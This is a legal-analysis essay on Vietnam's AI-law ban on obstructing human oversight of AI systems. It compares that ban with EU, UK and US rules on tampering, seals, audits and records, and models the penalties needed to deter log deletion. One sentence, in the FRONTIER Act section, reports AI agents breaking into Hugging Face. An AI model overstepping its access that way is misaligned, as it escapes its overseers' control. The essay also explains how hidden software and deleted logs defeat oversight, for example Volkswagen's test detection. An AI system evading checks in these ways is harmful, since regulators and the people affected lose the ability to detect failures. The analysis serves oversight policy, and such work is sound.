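The mismatch between Articles 7 and 14 seems to have arisen during drafting. Quốc hội's draft of 6 October, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), would have required providers and deployers of high-risk systems to establish mechanisms for human supervision, intervention and control. Article 7(4) now uses the same phrase for what it protects. Quốc hội's revised draft of 10 October, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), kept the duty in the same words.

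In both drafts, the article on prohibited cases covered kinds of AI system, such as those that manipulate people or assign them social credit scores, and did not mention obstruction. The ban on obstruction appears to have been added in the two months before the National Assembly adopted the law on 10 December. In the same period, the drafters replaced the duty to establish mechanisms with a duty to design for supervision and intervention. The ban refers to mechanisms "as prescribed in this Law", although the law no longer prescribes them in those words. The reference would have been much clearer under the October wording.

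The final law is also weaker on logs. Both drafts required providers to preserve the integrity of high-risk systems' logs. One passage in the 6 October draft also called for unalterable logs that recorded any human intervention and were kept for at least three years. The final law requires logs only to the extent necessary for conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets Article 14) and later inspection.

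Another deletion helped human oversight by removing a rule in the 10 October draft that would have forbidden deployers and users to intervene in a malfunctioning system without permission. Under that rule, a warehouse supervisor who stopped a faulty sorting system before reaching the provider might have broken the law. The final version requires deployers and users to record serious incidents, report them promptly and cooperate in fixing them.

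### Whom the ban binds, and from when

Article 7 bans certain acts without specifying who must commit them. Article 14 gives duties to providers, deployers and users, but the ban could also apply to an employee, contractor or consultant who is none of these. Article 2 limits the law to those who take part in AI research, development, provision, deployment or use in Vietnam.

An outsider who breaks into a system to disable its stop control is a harder case, because it is debatable whether an intruder "takes part" in AI activities. The law clearly applies to outsiders in some respects, since Article 29(4) makes them pay for the damage they cause. If Article 7(4) did not fit, a regulator could probably rely on Article 7(1), which prohibits taking over an AI system to break the law.

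Foreign companies raise a similar problem. The 6 October draft expressly covered foreign activities that affected users or the market in Vietnam. The final law has no such wording. A vendor in Singapore that remotely alters the logs of a hospital in Hanoi is probably providing a system in Vietnam, but a foreign subcontractor that has never dealt with the hospital could argue that it is not.

The extra time for systems already operating on 1 March 2026 covers the "compliance obligations" of providers and deployers, and a ban on sabotage is not obviously one of them. An engineer who disables an older system's override today therefore cannot safely rely on the extra time. He could still argue that the law does not yet require the provider to have an override, so he has not disabled a prescribed mechanism.

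### Whether intent is necessary

Article 7(4) does not mention intent, though other parts of the law do. Article 7(2) covers systems that people develop or use "for the following purposes", and its clause on deception requires the deceiver to act intentionally and systematically. Because the drafters required intent elsewhere, its absence from Article 7(4) suggests that carelessness might be enough to violate that provision.

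Some of the verbs in the prohibition suggest that a violation must be deliberate. A person is unlikely to falsify a log by accident, but a technician could easily disable an override while deleting old user accounts. Vietnam's general law on administrative violations also requires fault, which can include negligence, so a technician who checked carefully and was misled by faulty documentation should escape a penalty, while one who checked nothing might not.

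Intent could also affect the severity of the sanction, which under Article 29(1) depends on the nature, gravity and consequences of the violation. Deliberate sabotage is presumably graver than a mistake.

### Sanctions and enforcement

Violators face administrative sanctions or criminal prosecution, and must compensate anyone they harm. The law itself sets no fines or prison terms for the prohibited acts. A prosecutor would presumably need to find a matching offence in the Criminal Code, such as one on interfering with computer networks.

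Article 29(5) requires the government to issue detailed rules on administrative fines for violations "caused by artificial intelligence systems". That wording fits poorly when a manager or engineer obstructs oversight, because the person causes the violation, not the system. The government may instead be able to use its general power to set administrative penalties.

It has issued several penalty decrees in neighbouring fields this year:

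- Decree 330, of 19 August, covers cybersecurity and personal data, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Mức xử phạt vi phạm hành chính* (2026).
- Decree 363 covers violations concerning data, as Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Thu thập dữ liệu làm lộ thông tin nhạy cảm* (2026) reported in September.
- Decree 401 covers the digital technology industry, with fines of up to VND 200 million, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Loạt vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghệ số bị phạt* (2026). It takes effect on 22 December, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026).

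It is unclear whether any of these fines apply to obstructing human oversight. Decree 401 seems the most likely to apply, but the AI law repealed the AI chapter of the Law on Digital Technology Industry, which weakens the argument that AI violations fall under that industry's rules. Decree 330 might apply to someone who breaks into a system, but the violation would be the break-in, not the obstruction of oversight.

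The fines are also small. VND 200 million is about US$7,700, less than many companies would save by cutting one reviewer. VietNam News' *Lawmakers call for caution over higher administrative fines* (2026) describes a proposal to raise the general maximum to VND 1.5 billion (US$57,800) for individuals and VND 3 billion (US$115,500) for organisations. Even VND 3 billion would matter little to a large technology company. The company would probably lose more money if the authorities ordered it to suspend the system, which they can do after a serious incident or a dishonest declaration about the system's risk level.

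There appears to be no public official guidance on Article 7(4) and no public record of a penalty for breaching it. Any future penalties should become public, because Article 28 requires inspection conclusions and sanction decisions to be published.

Guidance on the prohibition may come indirectly, through rules on the high-risk duties. Article 14 requires the government to elaborate on those duties, but Article 7 has no such requirement for the prohibited acts. If the rules specified which override a medical system needs, for instance, they would also show which override nobody may disable. American business groups wrote to Prime Minister Lê Minh Hưng in May about their concerns over the law's implementing decree, according to a letter published by the software industry association BSA, *Quan ngại của Cộng đồng Doanh nghiệp Hoa Kỳ* (2026).

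### Four cases

The following cases assume that the system is high-risk and that its compliance deadline has passed, except where stated.

**A manager sets quotas that leave no time for review.** It is doubtful whether this counts as obstruction. Suppose a claims manager at an insurer gives reviewers 15 seconds per file, and they accept whatever the system recommends. In ordinary language, she has hindered their supervision of the system. But their screens work and they can still reject any recommendation, so she could argue that the oversight mechanism is intact but understaffed. The insurer may well have breached its separate duty to preserve people's ability to intervene. If every staffing failure also counted as obstruction, the ban would add little to that duty.

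The case against her becomes stronger if she targets intervention itself. Docking reviewers' pay for each rejection, for example, discourages them from using their power even when they have time. Keeping the quota after reviewers have told her in writing that they cannot read the files is less direct, but it makes it hard for her to claim ignorance. In a public agency, the quota would be particularly unfair to reviewers who make the final decision, because Article 27 makes them responsible for how they review and use an AI system's results.

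An engineer who disables an override is the clearest case, because *vô hiệu hóa* ("disable") describes exactly that act. The engineer's employer may also be liable if it ordered or tolerated the change, because Article 29 applies to both organisations and individuals. The law contains no express defence for following instructions.

The prohibition contains no exception for maintenance either. An engineer might turn off a faulty override for an hour to repair it while a supervisor watches the system and can shut it down. Treating that repair as a violation would be unreasonable, because people can still intervene. If the override is the only means of intervention, the engineer should stop the system until the override works again.

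How the ban applies to testing is less certain. Both October drafts excluded some research and testing inside a company, but the final law covers research and development. A safety team that disables an override on a test copy to see what happens might therefore seem to breach the ban. The team's best argument is that the law protects people's ability to supervise the real system, which the test does not affect.

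**A vendor that alters logs** is almost certainly breaking the law, but the applicable clause depends on who uses the logs. If hospital staff rely on an error log to notice when a diagnostic system is failing, the log is part of how they supervise the system. A vendor that deletes errors from it violates Article 7(4) by distorting a supervision mechanism.

If only state inspectors read the log, the vendor could argue that the log serves the state's supervision of the company and is not a mechanism for people to control the system. Article 7(5) would then fit better, since it prohibits concealing information that someone must disclose or account for, and falsifying mandatory information. A vendor may have legitimate reasons to change a log, such as correcting a wrong clock or removing patients' names, but it would be wise to keep the original entries and a record of each change.

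**A user removes a stop function.** If the system is high-risk, this clearly breaks the ban in Article 7(4), because the user has disabled a means of intervention. The user has probably also broken the rule in Article 14(3) against altering a system's features without permission. The deployer's consent may be a defence under Article 14(3), but nothing in Article 7(4) suggests that one person can waive the ban for another.

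It is unclear whether the ban applies to lower-risk systems. The law excludes personal, non-commercial use from its definition of a deployer but not from its definition of a user, so a hobbyist who removes the stop function from his own home robot is a user. The wider reading of the ban would cover him, but the narrow one would not, and Article 15 lets users of low-risk systems use them for lawful purposes on their own responsibility. Punishing him under such a vague clause would be hard to justify unless he endangered other people.

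### How the EU reaches similar conduct

The EU's AI Act has no general ban on obstructing oversight, but its provisions on honesty, access, modification and security cover some of what such a ban would cover.

Under Article 99(5), a company can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from authorities or the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The maximum fine is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though small companies face the lower of the two. A vendor could therefore be fined for answering a regulator's request with altered logs, but not, under this provision, for showing the same logs only to its customer's staff.

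Article 101 concerns providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large models behind chatbots. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they intentionally or negligently refuse it access to a model it wants to evaluate. The same maximum applies if they mislead the Commission or ignore its request for information. The article protects a public authority's oversight of a developer. It covers negligence as well as intentional conduct, whereas Vietnam's clause does not specify whether intent is required.

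Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties, as long as the system remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Removing the stop function would normally qualify because Article 14 requires one, and the person who removed it would then be responsible for a system that fails the requirements.

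This punishes sabotage indirectly, and it leaves a gap where the provider foresaw the change. If the provider's assessment covered a setting that lets an administrator turn off the override, using that setting may not count as a modification, though the deployer might still have failed to follow the instructions for use.

Article 15 requires providers to build high-risk systems that resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit weaknesses and alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. The Act does not regulate the attackers themselves, who fall under other laws, such as those on hacking.

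Providers and deployers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for ordinary breaches of the duties on high-risk systems, but those duties do not apply yet. The two laws compare as follows when applied to the four cases.

| Case | Vietnam, Article 7(4) | Closest rule in the EU's AI Act | Who would answer in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's quotas leave no time for review | Doubtful, stronger if she penalises overrides | Article 26: deployer must support its overseers | The employer |
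| Engineer disables an override | Clear, except for some repairs and tests | Article 14 if the provider did it; Article 25 if someone else did | The company responsible for the change |
| Vendor alters logs | Clear if staff use them to supervise; otherwise Article 7(5) | Logging duties; Article 99(5) if the vendor misleads an authority | The vendor |
| User removes a stop function | Clear if high-risk, otherwise doubtful | Article 25, if the modification is substantial | The user, as the new provider; uncertain for private use |

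The EU's rules are more detailed than Vietnam's and carry far larger fines. But the EU's rules mostly apply to companies according to their role, so if an employee sabotaged an override against her employer's wishes, the employer would usually be liable under the Act. Vietnam's ban could apply to the employee directly.

### Other countries

No other country's AI law appears to contain a ban as general as Vietnam's. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to arrange human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, a duty closer to Article 14 of Vietnam's law than to Article 7(4). California's law on frontier models prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. This would cover a developer that lied about its safeguards, but not an engineer who turned one off without telling anyone.

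## How do other fields of law punish tampering with safeguards?

Bans on interfering with safeguards are much older than AI, and they often accompany a general safety duty. The UK's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* contains both.

Section 2 requires employers to ensure their employees' health and safety as far as is "reasonably practicable". British courts have long read this to mean that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

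Section 8 forbids anyone to "intentionally or recklessly interfere with or misuse" things provided under the legislation for health, safety or welfare, and it requires no such comparison. The shift manager who taped down the guard switch on the dough mixer would probably break this rule even if nobody got hurt, and he could not defend himself by showing the guard slowed production. But a prosecutor would have to prove that he acted intentionally or recklessly, which section 2 does not require. The bakery might also breach section 2 if it tolerated the tape.

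The legislation that section 8 refers to includes section 2, so section 8 protects a guard from interference as soon as the bakery fits it to meet its general duty. Parliament did not have to list the protected devices. Vietnam's ban on obstructing oversight is probably narrower, because its AI law prescribes mechanisms for human intervention mainly in high-risk systems.

Section 33 makes it a crime to breach either section. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and an unlimited fine, according to *Health and safety at work etc act 1974*, an article in Designing Buildings, a construction industry wiki. Section 33 also makes it an offence to intentionally obstruct an inspector or to make a false entry in a safety record that the law requires. These last two offences protect the state's ability to check a workplace, rather than physical safeguards such as the machine guards covered by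 section 8.

### Emission controls and Volkswagen

The US Clean Air Act has separate rules for devices that measure pollution and devices that reduce it.

Anyone who knowingly "falsifies, tampers with, renders inaccurate, or fails to install" a required monitoring device or method commits a crime. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, doubled for a second conviction, according to the EPA, the federal environmental regulator. A company therefore cannot avoid liability by never installing the device.

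The scope of the clause is disputed. For decades the EPA used it against power plants and factories that manipulated measurements of their chimney emissions, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *US EPA and DOJ Bring Criminal Prosecution for Tampering* (2018). Prosecutors then began to apply it to on-board diagnostics, the computer system that checks a vehicle's emission controls. The EPA's slides *Tampering & Aftermarket Defeat Devices* (2019) describe these diagnostics as a "monitoring device or method". Sidley calls this interpretation aggressive because the clause is in the part of the Act that regulates fixed sources such as factories.

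A defendant named Coiteux, who was convicted on this theory, appealed. She argued that the theory conflicted with the statute's text and Congress's intent, and that people had no fair notice that the clause covered vehicles. Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Emissions Tampering* (2025) described the appeal, then pending, as the theory's first test in an appellate court.

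Other provisions protect the emission controls themselves. Nobody may remove or disable a control on a certified vehicle before its sale, or knowingly do so afterwards. It is also illegal to make, sell or install a "defeat device", a part with "a principal effect" of bypassing or disabling an emission control, if the person knows or should know of that use. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, quotes the full wording. The penalties are civil, and in January 2020 they were up to $48,192 per vehicle or engine for manufacturers and dealers, and up to $4,819 per vehicle, engine or device for anyone else, according to an EPA fact sheet.

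Volkswagen's engineers could not design a diesel engine that would both meet new US emissions limits and sell well, so they programmed the cars to recognise the standard driving pattern of an official test. This software, the "defeat device", let the emission controls work fully during a test but weakened them on the road. There the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

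According to the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen sold about 585,000 affected cars between 2009 and 2015. By 2012 some were breaking down, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. The engineers improved the software's ability to detect tests by having it check whether the steering wheel was turning. Volkswagen employees told customers and regulators that the update improved the cars.

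The scheme began to be exposed in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements taken on the road. Regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year before an employee disobeyed his superiors by revealing that the cars controlled emissions differently during tests.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. The court accepted the plea that April, and the company paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*, 2017). None of the three counts was for tampering. The Clean Air Act offence within the conspiracy count was making false statements to regulators. The EPA's claim over the sale of cars with defeat devices was civil, and Volkswagen settled it together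 with a customs claim for $1.45 billion.

The obstruction count was for destroying documents, not for the software's effect on tests. In late August 2015, as Volkswagen prepared to confess, a company lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was imminent and that they should check what they had. Several took this as a hint to delete files. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. To prove the offence, prosecutors had to show that the documents were destroyed knowingly and corruptly, to keep them out of an official proceeding.

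This count alone carried a maximum fine of only $500,000. But the obstruction also added three points to Volkswagen's culpability score under the federal sentencing guidelines, raising it to 11. Without those points, the bottom of the recommended range would have been about $13.7 billion instead of $17.1 billion. The final fine was far lower than either, mainly because prosecutors gave Volkswagen credit for $11 billion in compensation and environmental payments.

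### Broken seals and deleted messages

When the European Commission suspects that companies have formed a cartel, its officials can inspect their offices and seal rooms overnight. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover if someone breaks a seal "intentionally or negligently", or if the company produces incomplete records during an inspection. The maximum fine for the cartel itself is 10% of annual turnover.

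In May 2006, officials inspecting the energy company E.ON Energie in Munich locked documents in a room and put a plastic seal across the door. When someone peels off this kind of seal, it stays in one piece but permanently shows the word "VOID". The next morning, the seal had moved by about two millimetres and "VOID" was visible all over it. The officials had taken a key with them, but another 20 master keys were in circulation.

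The Commission fined E.ON €38 million, or 0.14% of its turnover, for breaking the seal "at least negligently". E.ON blamed a cleaning fluid, humidity, vibrations and the seal's age, and submitted sworn statements from the 20 keyholders that none of them had opened the door. It lost in both EU courts. In *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Commission did not have to prove that anyone had entered the room. The rule exists to prevent doubt about the evidence inside, and a broken seal is enough to create it.

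The judgment also required the Commission to show that the seal had been intact in the evening and altered by the morning. E.ON then needed actual evidence of a defect, because seals would be useless if a company could avoid liability just by saying they might be faulty. According to the court's press release, *E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012), the judges did not consider the fine excessive, given that a proven cartel could have cost E.ON 10% of its turnover.

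Under this strict rule, E.ON paid €38 million although nobody established who had touched the door or why. The rule is easier to defend in this case because E.ON controlled the building and had signed the record of the sealing, and the lower court had found that only people authorised by the company were inside that night.

The Commission applied the rule on incomplete records to International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF). During an inspection in March 2023, a senior employee learned that he was a target and deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor. Inspectors noticed the deletion when they examined his phone, and recovered most, possibly all, of the relevant messages.

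IFF still had to pay €15.9 million. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 24 June 2024* (2024), a fine of 0.30% of turnover would have been appropriate, but the Commission halved it because IFF admitted the deletion at once, helped restore the messages and accepted liability. The Commission fined the company rather than the employee because these rules bind businesses. It dealt with the deletion in separate proceedings, so the fine did not depend on whether IFF had joined a cartel.

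### Misled auditors and destroyed records

A listed company in the United States must have an independent accountant audit its financial statements. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects the auditor and the records.

Section 303 forbids a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, to "fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate, or mislead" the auditor. The ban, codified in the U.S. Code's *Improper influence on conduct of audits*, applies to acts meant to make the financial statements materially misleading. The SEC, the US securities regulator, implements the ban through *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits*, which also covers people who "should have known" that their conduct could have that result if it succeeded.

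The words about success mean that the rule can be broken even if the auditor is not deceived. A finance director who shows an auditor a forged sales contract breaks the rule even if the auditor spots the forgery and the published accounts are correct. Violations can lead to cease-and-desist orders, injunctions and civil or criminal penalties, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Update* (2003), a briefing by the law firm Dorsey.

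The same Act added section 1519 to the federal criminal code, which sets a maximum sentence of 20 years for anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a "record, document, or tangible object" with intent to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper administration of a federal matter. Earlier law punished people who persuaded others to shred documents but not those who did the shredding themselves, as SEC Actions' *SOX, the Destruction of Evidence And Dr. Seuss* explains.

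The prosecution of John Yates, a fisherman, tested how broadly those words apply. An officer inspecting his boat in the Gulf of Mexico found 72 undersized red grouper and told him to keep them as evidence. Yates had his crew throw them overboard. Prosecutors charged him under section 1519, among other offences, arguing that a fish is a tangible object. He was sentenced to 30 days in prison.

The Supreme Court reversed that conviction by five votes to four in 2015. It held that a "tangible object" in this section is one used to record or preserve information, according to SCOTUSblog's *Yates v. United States*. Justice Ginsburg's opinion had only four votes, and Justice Alito agreed with the result in a separate opinion, so her reasoning has less authority than the outcome. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought the real trouble was that Congress had made the law "too broad and undifferentiated",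 as the New York Times reported.

Section 1519 could already apply to some obstruction of AI oversight. A developer that deleted a model's logs to frustrate a federal investigation would be destroying records. An engineer who removed a physical stop switch would probably not violate it, because a switch does not record information. A vendor that hid errors only from its customer's reviewers would probably not violate it either, unless it also meant to obstruct a federal matter.

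### The rules compared

| Rule | Protected object | Who is bound | State of mind | Is proof of harm necessary? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK 1974 Act, section 8 | Things provided for health, safety or welfare under the legislation | Anyone | Intention or recklessness | No | Two years in prison and an unlimited fine |
| US Clean Air Act, monitors | Required monitoring devices and methods | Anyone | Knowledge | No | Two years in prison and a fine; doubled for a second conviction |
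| US Clean Air Act, defeat devices | Emission controls on vehicles | Anyone who makes, sells or installs the device | Knew or should have known | No | Civil: $48,192 per vehicle or engine for manufacturers and dealers, $4,819 for others (2020) |
| EU competition law, seals | The Commission's seals | Companies | Intention or negligence | No | 1% of turnover |
| EU competition law, records | Complete records during an inspection | Companies | Intention or negligence | No | 1% of turnover |
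| US audit rule | The auditor's judgement | Officers, directors and people under their direction | Knew or should have known | No, but the conduct must be capable of making the accounts misleading | Civil or criminal penalties |
| US section 1519 | Records, documents and objects that hold information | Anyone | Knowledge, with intent to obstruct | No | 20 years in prison |

None of these rules requires proof that the interference hurt anyone, but they differ on fault. Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for negligence, whereas the offence with the 20-year maximum requires intent to obstruct. Vietnam's ban can lead to criminal prosecution but does not mention intent, so it is less clear on this point than any of the other rules.

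### Where the comparison with AI holds

Many of the tools people use to oversee an AI system are as definite as a seal or a monitor. For example, a stop control either reaches the system or doesn't, and an administrator either has permission to reverse a decision or doesn't. A vendor that deletes errors from a hospital's log does much the same thing as a mechanic who reprograms a truck's diagnostics to report no faults. The Volkswagen case also shows that regulators can treat a few lines of code as a forbidden device, even when every physical part of the safeguard is intact.

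The older bans also depend on another rule to identify what they protect. The Clean Air Act covers monitors that it requires, and EU competition law covers seals that officials have lawfully affixed. Vietnam's phrase "as prescribed in this Law" works the same way. This method is harder to apply to AI because AI laws so far specify much less about which controls a particular system must have. A car manufacturer applying for certification, by contrast, has to describe its emission controls in detail, so everyone can find out later what the car should contain.

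Software also changes more often than a seal does. Any movement of E.ON's seal was suspicious because the seal was meant to stay in place. An AI provider may change its logging format or alert thresholds every few weeks for good reasons, so an altered setting is weaker evidence of tampering. Clean-air law partly addresses this problem by allowing some functions that weaken emission controls, for example to protect the engine from damage, but requiring the manufacturer to disclose and justify each one in advance. If the law required similar disclosure for AI systems, an undisclosed change to a system's override would also be suspicious.

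### Attention and authority

The comparison is weakest for the human part of oversight. No "VOID" mark appears when a reviewer stops reading the files or learns that her manager dislikes rejections. Her review can become worthless while her screen, her permissions and the log all remain intact, so an inspector who examined only the equipment would find nothing wrong.

The audit rule is the closest model for protecting a reviewer's judgement, because it is the only rule above that protects a person's judgement. It covers recognisable kinds of conduct, such as coercion and deception, and applies whether or not the auditor was attentive. A similar rule for AI could plainly cover a manager who threatened to dismiss a reviewer for stopping a system, or who gave her false figures for the system's accuracy.

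It would help less with the manager who allows 15 seconds per file. An auditor comes from outside the company and answers to professional standards, so pressure from the finance director is easy to recognise as improper. A reviewer of AI decisions usually works for the company that uses the system, and her manager is entitled to set her hours, targets and priorities. Those ordinary management decisions can reduce her attention without anyone deceiving or threatening her. Accounting rules also help a court decide whether financial statements are misleading, but there is no comparable standard for how carefully a person should review an AI system's output.

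A legislature could try to solve this with broader wording, such as a ban on weakening oversight by any means. In the disputes over fish and truck diagnostics, defendants could argue that they had no reason to expect the law to cover what they did, even though "tangible object" and "monitoring device" are fairly concrete terms. A manager charged with obstruction under such a ban for setting a tight quota would have a stronger argument than either Yates or Coiteux.

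## Why prohibit obstruction separately when safety duties already exist?

Lawmakers need a good reason to add a broad ban on obstruction to companies' existing safety duties, because such a ban can penalize people who had no fair warning. The main reason is that obstruction can destroy the evidence regulators need to enforce those duties. A separate ban also lets regulators avoid a difficult argument about risk, and it can apply to people who owe no safety duty.

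### What a regulator would have to prove

Suppose a company sells software that decides which hospital patients need a nurse most urgently and records every time a nurse overrules it. One of the company's engineers turns the recording off because it slows the system down, and nobody gets hurt.

Suppose a company's engineer switches off the record of what its AI system does in a hospital. To enforce a general safety duty, a regulator would have to establish how much the record reduced the risk to patients and whether the remaining risk was too high. The company's experts would probably say that the hospital had plenty of other checks. To enforce a ban on obstruction, the regulator would need to show only that the law protected the record and that the engineer switched it off with any intent or carelessness the ban required.

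The ban also applies before an accident, without requiring proof that a risk existed. British inspectors can already prosecute an employer for exposing workers to a risk that has not yet injured anyone, but they have to show that there was a risk.

AI laws usually assign safety duties to companies by role, such as developer, provider or deployer. A freelance technician who turns off a hospital's alerts while moving its software to a new server may have none of these roles. The hospital could sue him for breach of contract, but it won't if its own manager asked him to turn them off. A ban on obstruction that applies to everyone would cover both the technician and the manager.

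A clear ban could also help employees who report obstruction. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) criticises the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, for protecting only whistleblowers who report a violation of federal law. The draft would not protect an employee who warned officials about a serious but lawful danger. If federal law prohibited disabling a monitor, she could report that act without having to judge how dangerous it made the model.

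### The FRONTIER Act's balancing test

A safety duty that weighs benefits against risks can let a company give up a lot of oversight. The U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act uses the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets this standard if its precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill does not explain how to compare a benefit such as new medicines with a risk of mass deaths.

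Suppose an assessor values a model's expected benefits at $40 billion and its expected catastrophic losses at $10 billion. The developer then stops recording what the model does inside the company, which raises the expected losses to $12 billion. The benefits still far outweigh the losses, so the precautions remain acceptable under the bill's definition, even if keeping the records would have cost only $1 million. The more valuable the model, the more oversight its developer can drop and still meet that definition.

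British workplace law is stricter here because it weighs the burden of each precaution separately, whereas the FRONTIER Act's definition compares totals. An assessor could still advise the developer to keep the records, but would find it hard to call them necessary for a standard the developer already meets.

The $12 billion estimate also depends on the missing records. Without them, the assessor knows less about what the model does, and the true figure might be $60 billion. A balancing test is therefore a poor way to protect such evidence, because assessors need the evidence to apply the test.

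Under the bill, some oversight duties apply whatever a model's benefits. The largest developers, for example, must give a licensed assessor timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. A developer that refuses faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, and cannot defend itself by arguing that the model does more good than harm. This kind of rule may soon matter in practice, because Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

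However, the penalties for obstructing assessors have gaps. The clause that sets them omits the duties to keep assessment records for five years and to show officials the unredacted reports. It does cite a subsection on how state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, which gives developers no duties. That subsection comes just before the one on keeping records, so the drafters may have cited the wrong letter. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance, but an order would not restore deleted records. A general ban on obstruction would be a useful backstop for mistakes like this.

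Some members of Congress have also wanted more specific rules. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, an original sponsor of the Act, sought to add language on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act draft would let the government require specified levels of human oversight, and so in effect ban fully automated AI research. A company could not avoid such a requirement by pointing to its model's benefits.

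A ban on obstruction cannot replace a safety duty. Bullock notes that the Great American AI Act would let an agency penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or open its records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's recommendations. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the same framework, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and its July text has a similar weakness. A developer must describe in writing what it will do about an assessor's recommendations, but the bill does not clearly require it to follow them. A developer could therefore be completely open about its poor precautions without violating a ban on obstruction.

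### How obstruction defeats a fine

Suppose a company saves money by leaving out a safeguard, and the fine for doing so is $10 million. If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding out, the expected fine is $5 million. If the company deletes the logs that would reveal the omission, the chance falls to 5% and the expected fine to $0.5 million, so deleting them saves it $4.5 million on average.

A separate penalty for obstruction has to cancel that gain. If investigators discover one deletion in ten, the company expects to pay only a tenth of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed $45 million. The general formula is:

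minimum penalty = safety fine × (chance of detection without obstruction − chance of detection with it) ÷ chance of discovering the obstruction

Here that is $10 million × (0.50 − 0.05) ÷ 0.10 = $45 million. A penalty of $10 million, equal to the original fine, would add only $1 million in expected cost, and the company would still be $3.5 million better off.

The calculation assumes that the company knows these probabilities, cares only about its average financial loss, can pay the penalty and can delete logs at no cost. It also assumes that discovering the deletion does not reveal the missing safeguard. Nobody appears to have measured such probabilities for AI oversight, so the figures are illustrative. The next table shows how the result changes with these probabilities.

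| Change to the example | Gain from obstruction | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.5 million | $45 million |
| The safety fine doubles to $20 million | $9 million | $90 million |
| Investigators discover one deletion in five | $4.5 million | $22.5 million |
| Discovering the deletion also proves the breach, so the chance of the safety fine is 15% instead of 5% | $3.5 million | $35 million |
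| A backup copy of the logs keeps the chance of detection at 40% | $1 million | $10 million |

Doubling the safety fine makes obstruction twice as profitable, so lawmakers who raise safety fines need to raise the penalty for obstruction too. A court could also presume that a company with missing logs broke the safety rules, roughly as in the fourth row. That presumption reduces the gain from deleting logs but doesn't remove it.

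A large enough penalty for obstruction also restores the original fine's deterrent effect. If leaving out the safeguard saves $2 million and the company can safely delete its logs, it will leave out the safeguard and delete the logs, because it expects to pay only $0.5 million. If the penalty makes deleting the logs unprofitable, the company faces an expected fine of $5 million and should keep the safeguard.

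Raising the penalty for obstruction further would achieve nothing. The company can avoid that penalty by leaving its logs alone, so even a $1 billion penalty would not raise the expected cost of the missing safeguard above $5 million. If leaving out the safeguard saved $6 million, the company would still leave it out. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006), a study of how the law should treat evasion, makes the same point in general terms.

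A fine on the company may not deter the employee who obstructs oversight. A manager might delete error reports to earn a $20,000 bonus. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, she would have to risk losing more than $200,000 of her own for the expected loss to exceed the bonus. A fine paid by her employer would not deter her, though the risk of losing her career might.

The necessary penalty also depends on how visible the obstruction is. If a developer openly refuses to admit an assessor, the regulator will certainly find out, so the penalty only has to exceed the $4.5 million gain. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, reaching that amount would take five days. Secretly altering logs requires a much larger penalty because the regulator is less likely to find out.

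Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that when different kinds of tax evasion carry the same penalty, many taxpayers choose the kind that is hardest to detect. A flat fine for every form of obstruction would similarly encourage companies to doctor their logs instead of refusing to hand them over. Penalties should therefore be higher for hidden obstruction than for open refusal. Existing laws do not always follow this logic. EU competition law, for example, caps the fine for obstructing an inspection at a tenth of the maximum for the cartel itself.

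### Covering up the cover-up

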